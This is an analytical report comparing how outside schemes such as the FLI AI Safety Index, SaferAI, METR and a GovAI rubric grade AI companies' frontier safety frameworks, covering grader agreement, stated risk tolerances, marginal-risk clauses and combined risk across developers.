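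The wider scope shows where the industry is weakest. Anthropic got a B- for its framework but only a D+ for Existential Safety, the joint highest grade in that domain. Reviewers found that the leading companies scored above the rest because of their research records and support for outside researchers, and that none of them had an explicit strategy for controlling the systems they are trying to build. Someone who read only the frameworks could mistake a fairly detailed procedure for a plan that would still work with much more capable models.

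Testing has a similar gap. None of the nine companies had run controlled trials on its current flagship model to measure how much the model helps people cause harm. Capability thresholds often depend on that kind of help, as OpenAI's High threshold for biology does, so a company may lack the most direct evidence when deciding whether a model has crossed its threshold.

The index relies on public information, which limits its assessment of every domain. The institute can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume their reports are true. Nor can it always tell whether a company that discloses little is doing little. Under Governance, some reviewers found almost nothing to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that no one had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. That is weak evidence of a good culture, since employees may have no safe way to report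 retaliation.

Openness can even count against a company. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose the timing of its outside testing relative to its internal use of models. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess internal risks before broad use, but made no such recommendation to the companies that hadn't disclosed their timing. OpenAI still ranked first in Risk Assessment, so its openness probably helped more than it hurt, but other companies may notice that the disclosure drew criticism.

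The institute can't assess some important practices. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting model weights, so it looks at how they evaluate their models' cyber risks instead. But a company can measure a model's hacking ability very well and still store the weights badly. METR and SaferAI don't have better evidence on actual security, but they do grade what companies promise about it.

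The institute calls the benchmark results under Current Harms a floor and acknowledges that the domain probably understates real harm, since effects such as psychological dependence or damage to education are hard to measure or to attribute to one company. Business readers may also take the overall scores as a verdict on products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned them that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

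### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch is a narrower company-wide scheme that evaluates in technical detail how leading AI companies work to prevent catastrophic risks. Like the index, it covers more than a company's safety framework, but it doesn't average scores for catastrophic risk with scores for privacy or watermarking. His companion site, AI Safety Claims, tracks what companies say about the safety of their models.

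As of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed AI Lab Watch as last updated on 15 September 2025 and AI Safety Claims on 1 September 2025. Since then, Anthropic has rewritten its policy, and Google DeepMind and Meta have issued new frameworks. Grades from September 2025 are therefore based on a different set of documents from the one now in use.

The index's Existential Safety domain uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' technical safety research. The institute's staff add newer papers and the companies that Stein-Perlman didn't cover, and that work will grow with each edition if he doesn't resume updating the record. The institute describes the index as biannual, and the last winter edition came out in December.

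## Whether finding the right elements shows quality

Graders from METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute can read the same paragraph of a framework and draw different conclusions from it. One may conclude only that the paragraph is there. Another may judge how firmly and in how much detail it binds the company, and a third may judge whether doing what it describes would prevent a disaster.

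Promises to stop development show how far these judgements can differ. METR counts eight of the twelve frameworks, including Google DeepMind's, as having conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 10% for its promise to stop. They gave xAI 50%, the joint highest mark, although METR lists xAI as having no such condition. This is partly because SaferAI's criterion covers pausing either development or deployment, which METR treats as separate elements. But xAI has promised very little. It says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", wording that Stelling and colleagues themselves call heavily hedged.

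Neither METR's tick nor SaferAI's percentage shows whether a shutdown would come in time. To judge that, a grader would need to know how soon the company's tests would reveal the danger and whether someone could act before a thief copied the weights.

METR's nine elements and California's ten topics are about what a framework includes. SaferAI's percentages mostly measure how firm and detailed it is, and GovAI's two effectiveness grades are about whether it would work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers choose what to emphasise, so a reader can't tell which of these judgements a C+ reflects.

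The number of METR's nine elements that a company's framework contains predicts its SaferAI score fairly well. The six companies with all nine elements scored between 18% and 34%, and the other six scored between 8% and 18%. The correlation across all twelve is about 0.75. The count is enough for someone who only wants to know which frameworks are thin. But it can't separate Microsoft, at 18%, from Anthropic, at 34%, because both have all nine elements. It also does little to separate the five companies that SaferAI considers to be at the frontier, since four of them have all nine.

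### What SaferAI's percentages measure

Stelling and colleagues list as a limitation that they assess whether commitments are present, not their quality. This is surprising because their scale has seven marks, and recording presence alone would need only two. By quality they mean whether a process is well designed. They say their method can't detect, for example, that a company has set its capability thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or that it has promised outside audits but chosen auditors without the expertise or independence to do the job.

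One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement shows why a precise threshold isn't necessarily a good one. A model meets it by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. SaferAI credits OpenAI for using numbers. But a model that took a quarter of the time would fall short, as would one that kept up the required pace for only three weeks. Judging whether AI research at four times its 2024 speed is already too dangerous without extra safeguards requires knowledge of AI research, which a grader can't get from the threshold's wording.

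Google DeepMind changed a similar threshold in the other direction. Version 2 of its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantially accelerating AI research, while version 3 refers only to "historical rates". SaferAI marked the company down for losing precision, which is fair because outsiders now have less to check. But it would have deducted the same marks even if a doubling had been far too lenient a limit.

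The auditor example is similar. G42 scored 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance, and Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual reviews that cover only procedure. Under SaferAI's checklist, outside reviewers should ideally be fully independent and have enough access. But a company writes its framework before it hires a particular auditor, so a grader can credit only the promise of independence. The grader would need other evidence to tell whether the auditor gets most of its income from the company.

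SaferAI's description of its own method is a little too modest, though, because some of its criteria do reach into quality. Its checklist requires a company to base its thresholds on a model of how the harm would happen. Four other criteria require the company to show that its precautions would be enough:

- each capability threshold, together with the safeguards attached to it, keeps the remaining risk tolerable
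- the security measures meet their targets
- the deployment measures meet theirs
- there is evidence that the assurance processes would do their job

Under SaferAI's weights, these four criteria make up 8.25% of the total, so a company could in principle leave out all four arguments and still score almost 92%. No company scored above 50% on any of them, and none scored above 25% for showing that its deployment measures would suffice.

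High and low scores therefore support different conclusions. Stelling and colleagues write that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management, but they don't claim that a high score means the risk management is adequate. They say that moving the median company up to the peer ceiling could be a substantial safety improvement, but only "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". Nobody appears to have tested that assumption, and it would be hard to test without a record of disasters.

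### Comparing the 65 criteria with the 21 indicators

Stelling and colleagues claim that frameworks scoring high on their 65 criteria would also do well on broader rubrics. They make this claim in a footnote, while explaining how they turned general ideas such as robustness and clarity into specific practices. No GovAI grades exist to check this against, but we can compare what graders would look for under each scheme.

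The table compares Alaga and colleagues' 21 indicators with SaferAI's criteria and checklists. "Close" means that at least one SaferAI criterion covers substantially the same question. "Partial" means that SaferAI covers only part of it, or mentions it while grading something else. These ratings are judgements, and another reader might rate a few rows differently.

| GovAI criterion | Indicator | Nearest SaferAI criteria | Match |
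|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Causal pathways | Published risk models; reasons why thresholds and safeguards keep risk tolerable | Close |
| Credibility | Empirical evidence | Proof that security, deployment measures and assurance processes suffice | Close |
| Credibility | Expert opinion | Outside review of risk models, whatever the reviewers conclude | Partial |
| Robustness | Safety margins | Mentioned under two other criteria | Partial |
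| Robustness | Redundancy | Separate marks for three kinds of safeguard | Partial |
| Robustness | Stress testing | Tests of the safeguards, but not of the whole framework | Partial |
| Robustness | Revisions | One example of a good risk culture | Partial |
| Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments | Credible plans for developing assurance processes | Partial |
| Feasibility | Developer's competence | Expertise of the team that searches for unknown risks | Partial |
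| Feasibility | Resources committed | Time and resources for that team; staff for the risk officer | Partial |
| Compliance | Ownership | A named owner for each risk | Close |
| Compliance | Incentives | None | None |
| Compliance | Monitoring | Internal audit; whistleblowing; safety drills | Close |
| Compliance | Oversight | Risk officer; central risk team; board committee | Close |
| Empowerment | Access | Access for the team that searches for unknown risks; staff for the risk officer | Partial |
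| Empowerment | Independence | Independence of the risk officer; people who can challenge management | Partial |
| Transparency | Clarity | No separate criterion, but firm wording raises many marks | Partial |
| Transparency | Comprehensiveness | No separate criterion, but detail raises most marks | Partial |
| Transparency | Rationales | Reasons for leaving out risks and for the choice of testing intervals | Close |
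| External scrutiny | Expert review | Outside review of risks and controls | Close |
| External scrutiny | Safety audits | Outside audit of adherence to the framework | Close |

Of the 21 indicators, eight have a close match, twelve have a partial match and one has none. The claim is most convincing for external scrutiny, where both indicators match, and for compliance, where three of the four do. A company that did well on SaferAI's governance criteria would probably also get a decent compliance grade from a GovAI panel.

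The claim is weakest on robustness, one of the two ideas Stelling and colleagues had in mind when they made it. None of the four robustness indicators has a close match. For example, a company that never revised its framework would lose very little of its SaferAI score, because updating appears only as one example of a good risk culture, a criterion worth less than 1% of the total.

SaferAI also gives a company no extra credit for having both outside verification of its security measures and its own definitions and proof. Only the higher of the two scores counts. SaferAI scores deployment measures the same way. No company's outside verification scored higher than its own work in either area, so the two outside verification criteria didn't affect any company's total.

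This is odd in a scheme that borrows from aviation and nuclear power. Alaga and colleagues point out that engineers in both industries use several complementary safeguards, so that one failure doesn't lead straight to an accident. SaferAI justifies its rule by saying that companies can reach the same objective in different ways. That makes sense for judging whether someone competent has checked the safeguards, but a second check is worth having in case that person makes a mistake. Alaga and colleagues add that robustness has downsides, and ask graders to consider whether an extra layer reduces risk enough to justify them.

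Feasibility is the other large gap. To get full marks from SaferAI, a company would need, among other things, published risk models for every domain, outside teams searching for unknown dangers, an independent risk officer and advance proof that its safeguards would work. If a company with 60 staff promised all of this, SaferAI would score the promises. A GovAI panel would also consider whether the science exists yet, whether anyone else has managed it and whether 60 people could do it, and might well give an F for feasibility. So on the hardest criteria, promising more could raise a company's SaferAI score but lower its GovAI grade.

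Incentives are the only GovAI indicator with no match at all among SaferAI's 65 criteria. Alaga and colleagues suggest that companies reward staff who comply with the framework and impose disciplinary or financial consequences on those who don't. SaferAI gives marks for protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, which removes one penalty for speaking up, but a company could score 100% on every criterion while paying its executives large bonuses for launching on time.

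The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded the frameworks of five companies that SaferAI also scored. They ranked Anthropic first, then OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. SaferAI's order is the same except that Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind. This agreement only weakly supports the idea that a detailed list and an expert's general impression lead to similar results, because the institute's reviewers worked partly from SaferAI's evidence.

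### What the broader rubric leaves out

Some of SaferAI's criteria have no counterpart among GovAI's indicators either. SaferAI gives 5% of its total to searching for unknown risks before release, and another 1.25% to looking for new ones after release. Alaga and colleagues cite "unknown unknowns" as a reason to grade robustness, but their four robustness indicators are mostly about withstanding unexpected risks. A company that has generous safety margins and several layers of defence but doesn't search for new dangers could still get a good grade.

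GovAI's 21 indicators don't mention a policy for halting development either, though Alaga and colleagues describe "red lines", points at which a developer must pause and reassess, as a usual part of a safety framework. SaferAI gives this policy 3.25% of the total, and its checklist includes how the company would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use. The indicators also omit testing schedules, incident procedures and a stated risk tolerance.

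Alaga and colleagues could reply that a good panel would notice these gaps anyway. If a company has no way of stopping, it is hard to see how its framework would keep risk acceptable, so its credibility grade should be lower. But a tired grader may miss the gap, and a list would require them to look for a pause policy. An open question is also useful because the people who wrote the list may have forgotten something.

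A panel answering an open question can also reward a good framework that looks nothing like the existing ones. Alaga and colleagues suggest that the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. A company could write that policy in a paragraph, and a panel might give it an A for credibility. SaferAI would credit the promise to stop but find almost nothing else to mark, so the company would score a few percent. Few companies are likely to adopt such a policy, but the example shows that a low SaferAI score doesn't prove that a framework would fail.

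### What it costs to judge quality

The main difficulty is finding people who can do it. Alaga and colleagues would like a survey to have more than 20 participants, but expect this will often be impossible because relevant expertise is scarce and the survey takes time to fill in. If 20 experts graded twelve frameworks on seven criteria, they would give 1,680 grades. SaferAI needed 780 scores, which four researchers produced and checked from a little over 100 pages of company documents. This was still a lot of work because they had to write out reasons for every score, but they didn't have to decide whether each safeguard would stop a biologist.

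Few people know enough about all the subjects involved. A specialist in pathogens may have no view on whether a company's security would stop a foreign intelligence service, and an auditor may have no view on either subject. Each expert could grade only the parts they understand, which is how the Future of Life Institute assigns its domains. Each grade would then reflect fewer people's judgment.

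The boundaries between grades are also a problem. In GovAI's definitions, a company's effort is "just short of commensurate with the stakes" for a C, not commensurate for a D, clearly not commensurate for an E, and far from commensurate for an F. A grader therefore has to judge how much effort the stakes warrant, and experts disagree widely about that. Two graders could agree on a framework's weaknesses but give it a C and an E, because one thinks catastrophe is ten times more likely than the other does.

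SaferAI has a milder version of this problem. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people might disagree about whether a passage satisfies a checklist item, but a reader who disagrees can look at the passage. Much of a GovAI grade would depend on beliefs about the world that may never appear in the written reasons.

Quality grades also give companies less help. Alaga and colleagues accept that their rubric shows a company what to improve but not how. SaferAI attaches a suggestion to each of its 780 scores. The suggestions make improvement easier, but following them raises a company's score whether or not it reduces risk. If SaferAI is wrong about a practice, all twelve companies could adopt it and appear safer than they are.

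### How often graders agree

No one appears to have published how often two independent graders give the same framework the same mark, which would help show whether quality grades depend on who gives them. Stelling and colleagues settled their differences before publishing, so there is no second set of scores to compare. Alaga and colleagues suggest surveying graders and reporting how much the grades vary on each criterion, but nobody has run the survey.

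The closest evidence is METR's two readings of the twelve frameworks, which record only whether each element is present. The readings agree on 94% of entries, but a good deal of that agreement is expected by chance because most entries are marked as present. Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI models acting as judges agreed more than 90% of the time on whether research plans had ethical problems, but kappa was below 0.25 because nearly all the plans had none. For METR's two readings, kappa is high, between about 0.76 and 0.80 depending on how many of the changed entries went from present to absent, but METR did both readings itself.

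Assessors usually agree less when they grade by degree. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a comparable exercise in which two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched for 60% of the controls and were within one level of each other for 29 of the 30. Kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalises larger disagreements.

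The assessors disagreed most when the only evidence was a written description. For example, a project's documentation might describe vulnerability scanning that nothing in the software enforced. A grader who reads only safety frameworks always has this problem, so 60% may be optimistic for them.

Marking on a percentage scale looks even less reliable. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business-school cases marked answers to open-ended questions. Only 46.7% of their pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, even though they worked from the same cases and shared reference solutions, which don't exist for safety frameworks.

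A written rubric probably helps graders agree. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) used AI models to grade how serious the omissions in clinical notes were. Two models without a rubric had a kappa of 0.177, and two with one had a kappa of 0.662. The two pairs were made up of different models and included no people, so this is only suggestive. The rubric also changed the grades, since one family of models rated 64% of omissions as critical with it and 51% without it. Graders who share a rubric may agree more because it leads them to make the same mistakes.

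Disagreement over single criteria matters less when a score combines many of them. Suppose a second team rescored SaferAI's criteria and differed on 40% of them, each time by one step of the scale in a random direction. With SaferAI's weights, a company's total would typically move by 1 to 2.5 points. That could easily reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are one point apart, but it would rarely close the nine-point gap between OpenAI and G42. If the second team were instead consistently stricter, every company's score would fall, and the order might hardly change.

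GovAI's seven letter grades are not combined, so disagreements between graders don't average out. If two graders agreed on each grade 60% of the time, independently of the other grades, they would give a framework the same seven grades only about 3% of the time. Most of their differences would probably be a single letter. But a single letter can separate an effort that falls just short of what the stakes demand (C) from one that is not commensurate with them (D).

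## Whether a framework must state how much risk it accepts

A panel using the GovAI rubric has to judge whether a framework keeps risk acceptable, but companies almost never say how much risk they consider acceptable. Several describe the harm they want to prevent, and a few quantify it. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's figure for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

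These figures give the severity of a harm but not its probability, so they don't limit risk. A company could publish xAI's sentence whether it privately put the chance of its model helping to kill 100 people in a given year at 1 in 10 or 1 in a million.

Regulators in other industries include the probability of harm when they state how much risk they accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of Britain's nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The harm is one death at both thresholds, so whether the risk is acceptable depends only on its probability.

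A risk tolerance also needs a time period. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour and nuclear power limits per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit AI companies, but point out that a group could take several years to develop a biological weapon, so a one-year limit might miss that risk.

### Where the schemes put tolerance

Neither GovAI's 21 indicators nor METR's nine elements include a stated risk tolerance. The Future of Life Institute includes it under risk analysis and evaluation, one of its four framework indicators, so a reviewer can weigh it heavily or ignore it.

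SaferAI scores tolerance directly, through five criteria that together make up 8.75% of a company's total.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of total | Highest score | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tolerance for every risk, at least in words | 2.3% | 75% | Meta |
| A probability for every risk, attached to a scenario or a number | 2.3% | 10% | Meta, OpenAI, Magic |
| Severity and probability both in numbers | 2.3% | 0% | None |
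| Public consultation or guidance from regulators | 0.9% | 10% | Google DeepMind |
| Reasons for departing from other industries' norms | 0.9% | 0% | None |

Meta scored highest across the five criteria, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The other nine companies scored below 10%, and the median was 7%. Meta earned about 20 of its 22 points on the first criterion by listing outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. It did not give a probability for any of them.

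A company that copied its competitors' best practices would score at most 23% on risk tolerance, compared with 75% on governance, because no company has yet written the kind of limit that SaferAI wants.

Some of the scoring is hard to follow. OpenAI got 10% on the second criterion for its definition of severe harm, while xAI got 0% with a similar definition. Google DeepMind scored only 4% for having a tolerance, but it got 50%, the highest of the twelve, for showing that its thresholds and safeguards keep risk below the tolerance. Stelling and colleagues gave it the 50% for its reasons for matching stronger security to more dangerous models. Those reasons are useful, but they don't show how much risk is left.

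Frameworks' statements of accepted risk are weakest for loss of control. xAI states no risk tolerance for it, and Google DeepMind declines to set acceptance criteria for misalignment because it regards its thresholds there as exploratory.

A company could also raise its score with little effort. If xAI stated a probability and a severity for every risk it covers, it could gain up to 4.7 points and roughly match Google DeepMind's score. The two criteria for those points don't require the probability to be sensible or the company's models to stay within it.

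### Reasons to state a limit

A company that releases a model accepts the remaining risk, whether or not it has written down a number. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated limit sets its risk tolerance implicitly through its choice of safeguards, which makes that tolerance hard for outsiders to scrutinise. If a company wrote that it accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that its model would contribute to an attack killing 10,000 people, a biologist could argue that the model was riskier than that, and a campaigner could argue that 1 in 1,000 was far too high.

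A stated limit also makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its standards. Version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework described its threshold for chemical and biological weapons using specific examples, including self-replicating agents. Version 3 refers to "uplift in reference scenarios". An outsider can see that the wording became vaguer, but can't tell whether the company now accepts more risk. If a stated limit changed from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, anyone could see that it had become ten times looser. However, a company could still keep the same limit and make its risk estimates more optimistic.

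Koessler and colleagues add that a company that sets a limit in advance can't wait for its test results and then decide they are acceptable. A common unit such as expected deaths would also let the company check whether it is equally strict about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concede that a company could get this second benefit by estimating its risks without setting a limit.

Stating a probability of harm could even make a framework less strict. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was. A threshold set this way may be too cautious if something else, such as better defences, would usually prevent the harm.

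### Reasons to leave it out

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few AI incidents, so estimates depend on risk models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold intelligence on how many people might attempt an attack and how capable they are.

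In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues describe further obstacles. Small changes in prompting can alter test results. Many safeguards have no long record of use, so their effectiveness is uncertain. Some harms appear only after other businesses have built a model into their products, well after the developer has assessed it. Companies also have little guidance on how to turn capability test results into a broader estimate of risk.

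A precise limit can therefore give a false impression of rigour. Suppose a company accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and three experts estimate the actual risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The average of their estimates is about 1 in 300, more than 30 times the limit. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use for numbers this far apart, is about 1 in 21,500, less than half the limit. The company could pass or fail depending on how the estimates are combined, and few readers would notice that choice.

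Companies would have a reason to make the choice that suits them. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk limits create an incentive to produce low estimates, and suggest giving each step of the estimate to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one assessor would estimate how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the agent, and others how much it helps with growing, formulating and releasing it. This makes the total harder to rig, but a shared bias would still compound. If all five assessors set their probabilities a fifth too low, the combined probability would be about two-thirds too low.

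Liability also gives companies a reason not to state how much risk they accept. California can fine developers for violating their own frameworks, so a firm promise carries a legal risk that a vague one may not. The fines would matter little to the largest developers, but a written statement accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death would be awkward in any later lawsuit. A prosecutor would probably rely on the company's own estimates to show that it had exceeded its limit, so the law might also discourage companies from making such estimates. A company's silence is understandable given these risks, but they don't make silence better for the public.

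There is also no obvious number to copy from other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British limits for transporting dangerous substances were at the lenient end, and Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels were at the strict end. SaferAI marks companies down for departing from other industries' norms without justification, but these norms differ by a factor of 100,000.

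Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make this judgement implicitly each time they release a model. They see the difficulty of choosing a number as a reason to start the discussion early.

### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

They propose a compromise. A company would define how much risk it accepts, model how its AI could cause harm, and work out the capability threshold at which the risk would exceed that limit. Reaching the threshold would trigger safeguards. The company would mostly rely on the threshold in day-to-day decisions, because capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

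Larch, the company invented earlier to illustrate GovAI's rubric, shows how this could work. Its rule was to delay a release if novices using its model scored at least twice as high as novices without it, but it gave no reason for choosing "twice". Suppose that 50 novices a year try to make the pathogen, each with a one in a million chance of success without AI. Larch decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful attack. If the chance of success rises in proportion to the test score, a model that doubles the score adds about 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit, and a model that triples it reaches the limit.

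If 500 novices tried each year, Larch would reach its limit when scores rose by only 20%, and its original rule would be far too lenient. Larch probably doesn't know how many people would try. But if it wrote down its calculation, readers could at least see which assumption to challenge, and a government with better intelligence could correct it.

Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them. If the estimated risk passed the limit, the company might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, possibly one that could veto the release. It could also keep a capability threshold that looked too lenient given the risk estimate, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability brought large benefits. Campos and colleagues are stricter and would have the company pause.

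Under the looser version, outsiders can't easily hold a company to its number, because the number is only one consideration among several. This version would still improve on the current frameworks, since a company would have to publish a limit and explain its thresholds. Schuett and Anderljung co-wrote GovAI's rubric later in 2024. Under its indicators on causal pathways and evidence, a company could score higher for including a calculation like Larch's, but wouldn't automatically lose marks for omitting one.

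### Attempts to estimate the risk

Researchers have begun to produce the risk estimates that a stated limit would require. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into mapping the routes from a hazard to a harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each route.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk in a world without language models. The researchers estimate each step of a scenario from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, ask a specialist to review it, and then estimate how much AI would add. To test one reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent, along with the reasons given for them. This check is sensible because a reviewer who approves any plausible-looking number adds little, but three planted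 errors and one expert are too few to show how reliable reviewers generally are.

Cyberattack risk is the easiest to quantify because criminals attack often enough to leave data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models scenarios such as phishing, data theft and ransomware against small businesses. It breaks each scenario into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and links the steps in a network of probabilities to estimate the baseline risk and how much AI adds. There is no comparable record for engineered pandemics. Loss of control is even harder to quantify because there is no past rate of AI systems escaping their developers to use as a baseline.

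Other proposals cover how to use the estimates. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, with the response to each fixed in advance. *CENTRY* (2026) defines risk as the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability over a set period. It gives each component of the system a share of a total "risk budget".

Expected harm is convenient because it reduces risk to one number, but it doesn't distinguish frequent small harms from rare disasters. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators more often set several pairs of severity and likelihood, which lets them be stricter about the largest disasters. *CENTRY* also points out that the risk from the same model can change when the company releases it to more people or under different conditions, so a company that stated a limit would have to keep revising its estimate after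 release.

### What the EU requires

The EU's Code of Practice commits signatories to specifying in advance their criteria for accepting a systemic risk, but doesn't make them state a probability. They must then determine whether a model's risks meet those criteria, and use the result to decide whether to develop, sell or use the model (text as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must define their risk tiers in advance, based on model capabilities, so that a company can't relax its chosen level just before a release. This protects against the after-the-fact reasoning that worries Koessler and colleagues.

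A company could apparently meet the rule with tiers like OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", if they were measurable and the company justified them. The AI Office would then know which capabilities the company accepts, but might not know whether it puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The Code therefore requires more than GovAI's indicators but less than SaferAI's criteria.

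### Marginal-risk clauses

Some companies judge a model by how much it adds to existing risk. This is often reasonable, and the cyber estimates above work the same way. Koessler and colleagues recommend it for risks that existed before AI, as long as the company states the increase in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

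A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. OpenAI uses both, since its High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while another clause lets OpenAI consider its competitors' current models.

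The GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks in October 2025 referred to this second kind of comparison.

| Company | Provision as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones; would then argue for US regulation |
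| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another developer's model reaches High or Critical without comparable ones; would announce this and stay more protective than that developer |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security levels if its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Sets thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| Microsoft | Considers how much a model adds to other available tools, including open-weight models |
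| Amazon | Considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools |

Reviewers disagree about when Google DeepMind's framework first said that its commitments could depend on what other companies do. Stelling and colleagues found no such clause in version 2 and marked version 3 down for adding one. Williams and colleagues trace the idea to version 2, which said that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and note that version 3 dropped that line. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and version 3 removed its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

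The argument for these clauses is that attackers can choose which model to use. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, criminals will use that one, and a second company's expensive filters will protect hardly anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models whose weights anyone can download, arguing that a model adds little risk if its capabilities are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has also warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

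To use such a clause properly, a company would have to show that its rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 while still working out whether the model had passed one of the company's own thresholds. Anthropic would know even less about a competitor's model, and competitors may keep some of their safeguards secret.

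The harm can grow even if the rival really is careless. Some harms, such as bad health advice, increase with the number of people using unsafe models. An attacker may also combine two models with different strengths.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If twelve companies in turn each released a model 10% riskier than the last, each judging the increase to be small, the final model would be more than three times as risky as the starting model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially, but it still suggests comparing a new model with other available models to find its marginal risk.

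Other industries also compare themselves with competitors, but usually in a different way. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport principle that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That principle uses good practice as the benchmark, whereas the AI clauses let a company relax because a rival is careless. The nearest parallel is in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus that others already hold may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

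A stated tolerance would show how much risk a company could accept under a clause of this kind. Without one, OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer lets its own standards fall whenever the other developer's do. SaferAI's ranking doesn't show this very well, since Meta scores highest on tolerance even though its thresholds depend heavily on what other tools can already do.

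### Twelve developers at 1% each

Even if a framework states how much risk its developer accepts, the public bears the combined risk from all developers. If the twelve developers whose frameworks SaferAI scored each accepted a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 11% a year (1 − 0.99¹²). Over ten years, it would be about 70%.

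Each developer could still describe its own contribution as small, because the yearly risk would fall by only about 0.9 percentage points if any one of the twelve closed. A company's marginal risk can also look smaller because its rivals are more dangerous. Under the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, a commenter imagines three developers that are each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The total risk would be 99.2%, or 96% without one of them, so each could claim to add about three points.

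The independence assumption fits loss of control better than misuse. If each company might lose control of its own system for its own reasons, each additional company adds another chance of disaster. But if the danger comes from a fixed number of terrorists who will all choose the model with the weakest safeguards, the total risk depends mostly on the worst company, and twelve developers at 1% each might add up to little more than 1%. Marginal-risk clauses are therefore easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses, as Williams and colleagues describe them, apply to dangerous capabilities in general without distinguishing between the two.

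To keep the total from independent risks at 1% a year, each of the twelve developers could accept an annual risk of at most about 1 in 1,200. If the number of developers doubled, each one's share would roughly halve, so a company that had stayed within its own limit could still need a stricter one because competitors had entered the market.

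## Who may set the limit and who may give the grade

Suppose Larch, the invented company from earlier sections, announces that it will accept at most a 1 in 10 million chance per year that its models contribute to a mass killing. No real AI company has published a limit that strict. Larch's three founders chose the number informally and can change it next week. The people who would die in such an attack had no say in the limit, and most of them have never used the model.

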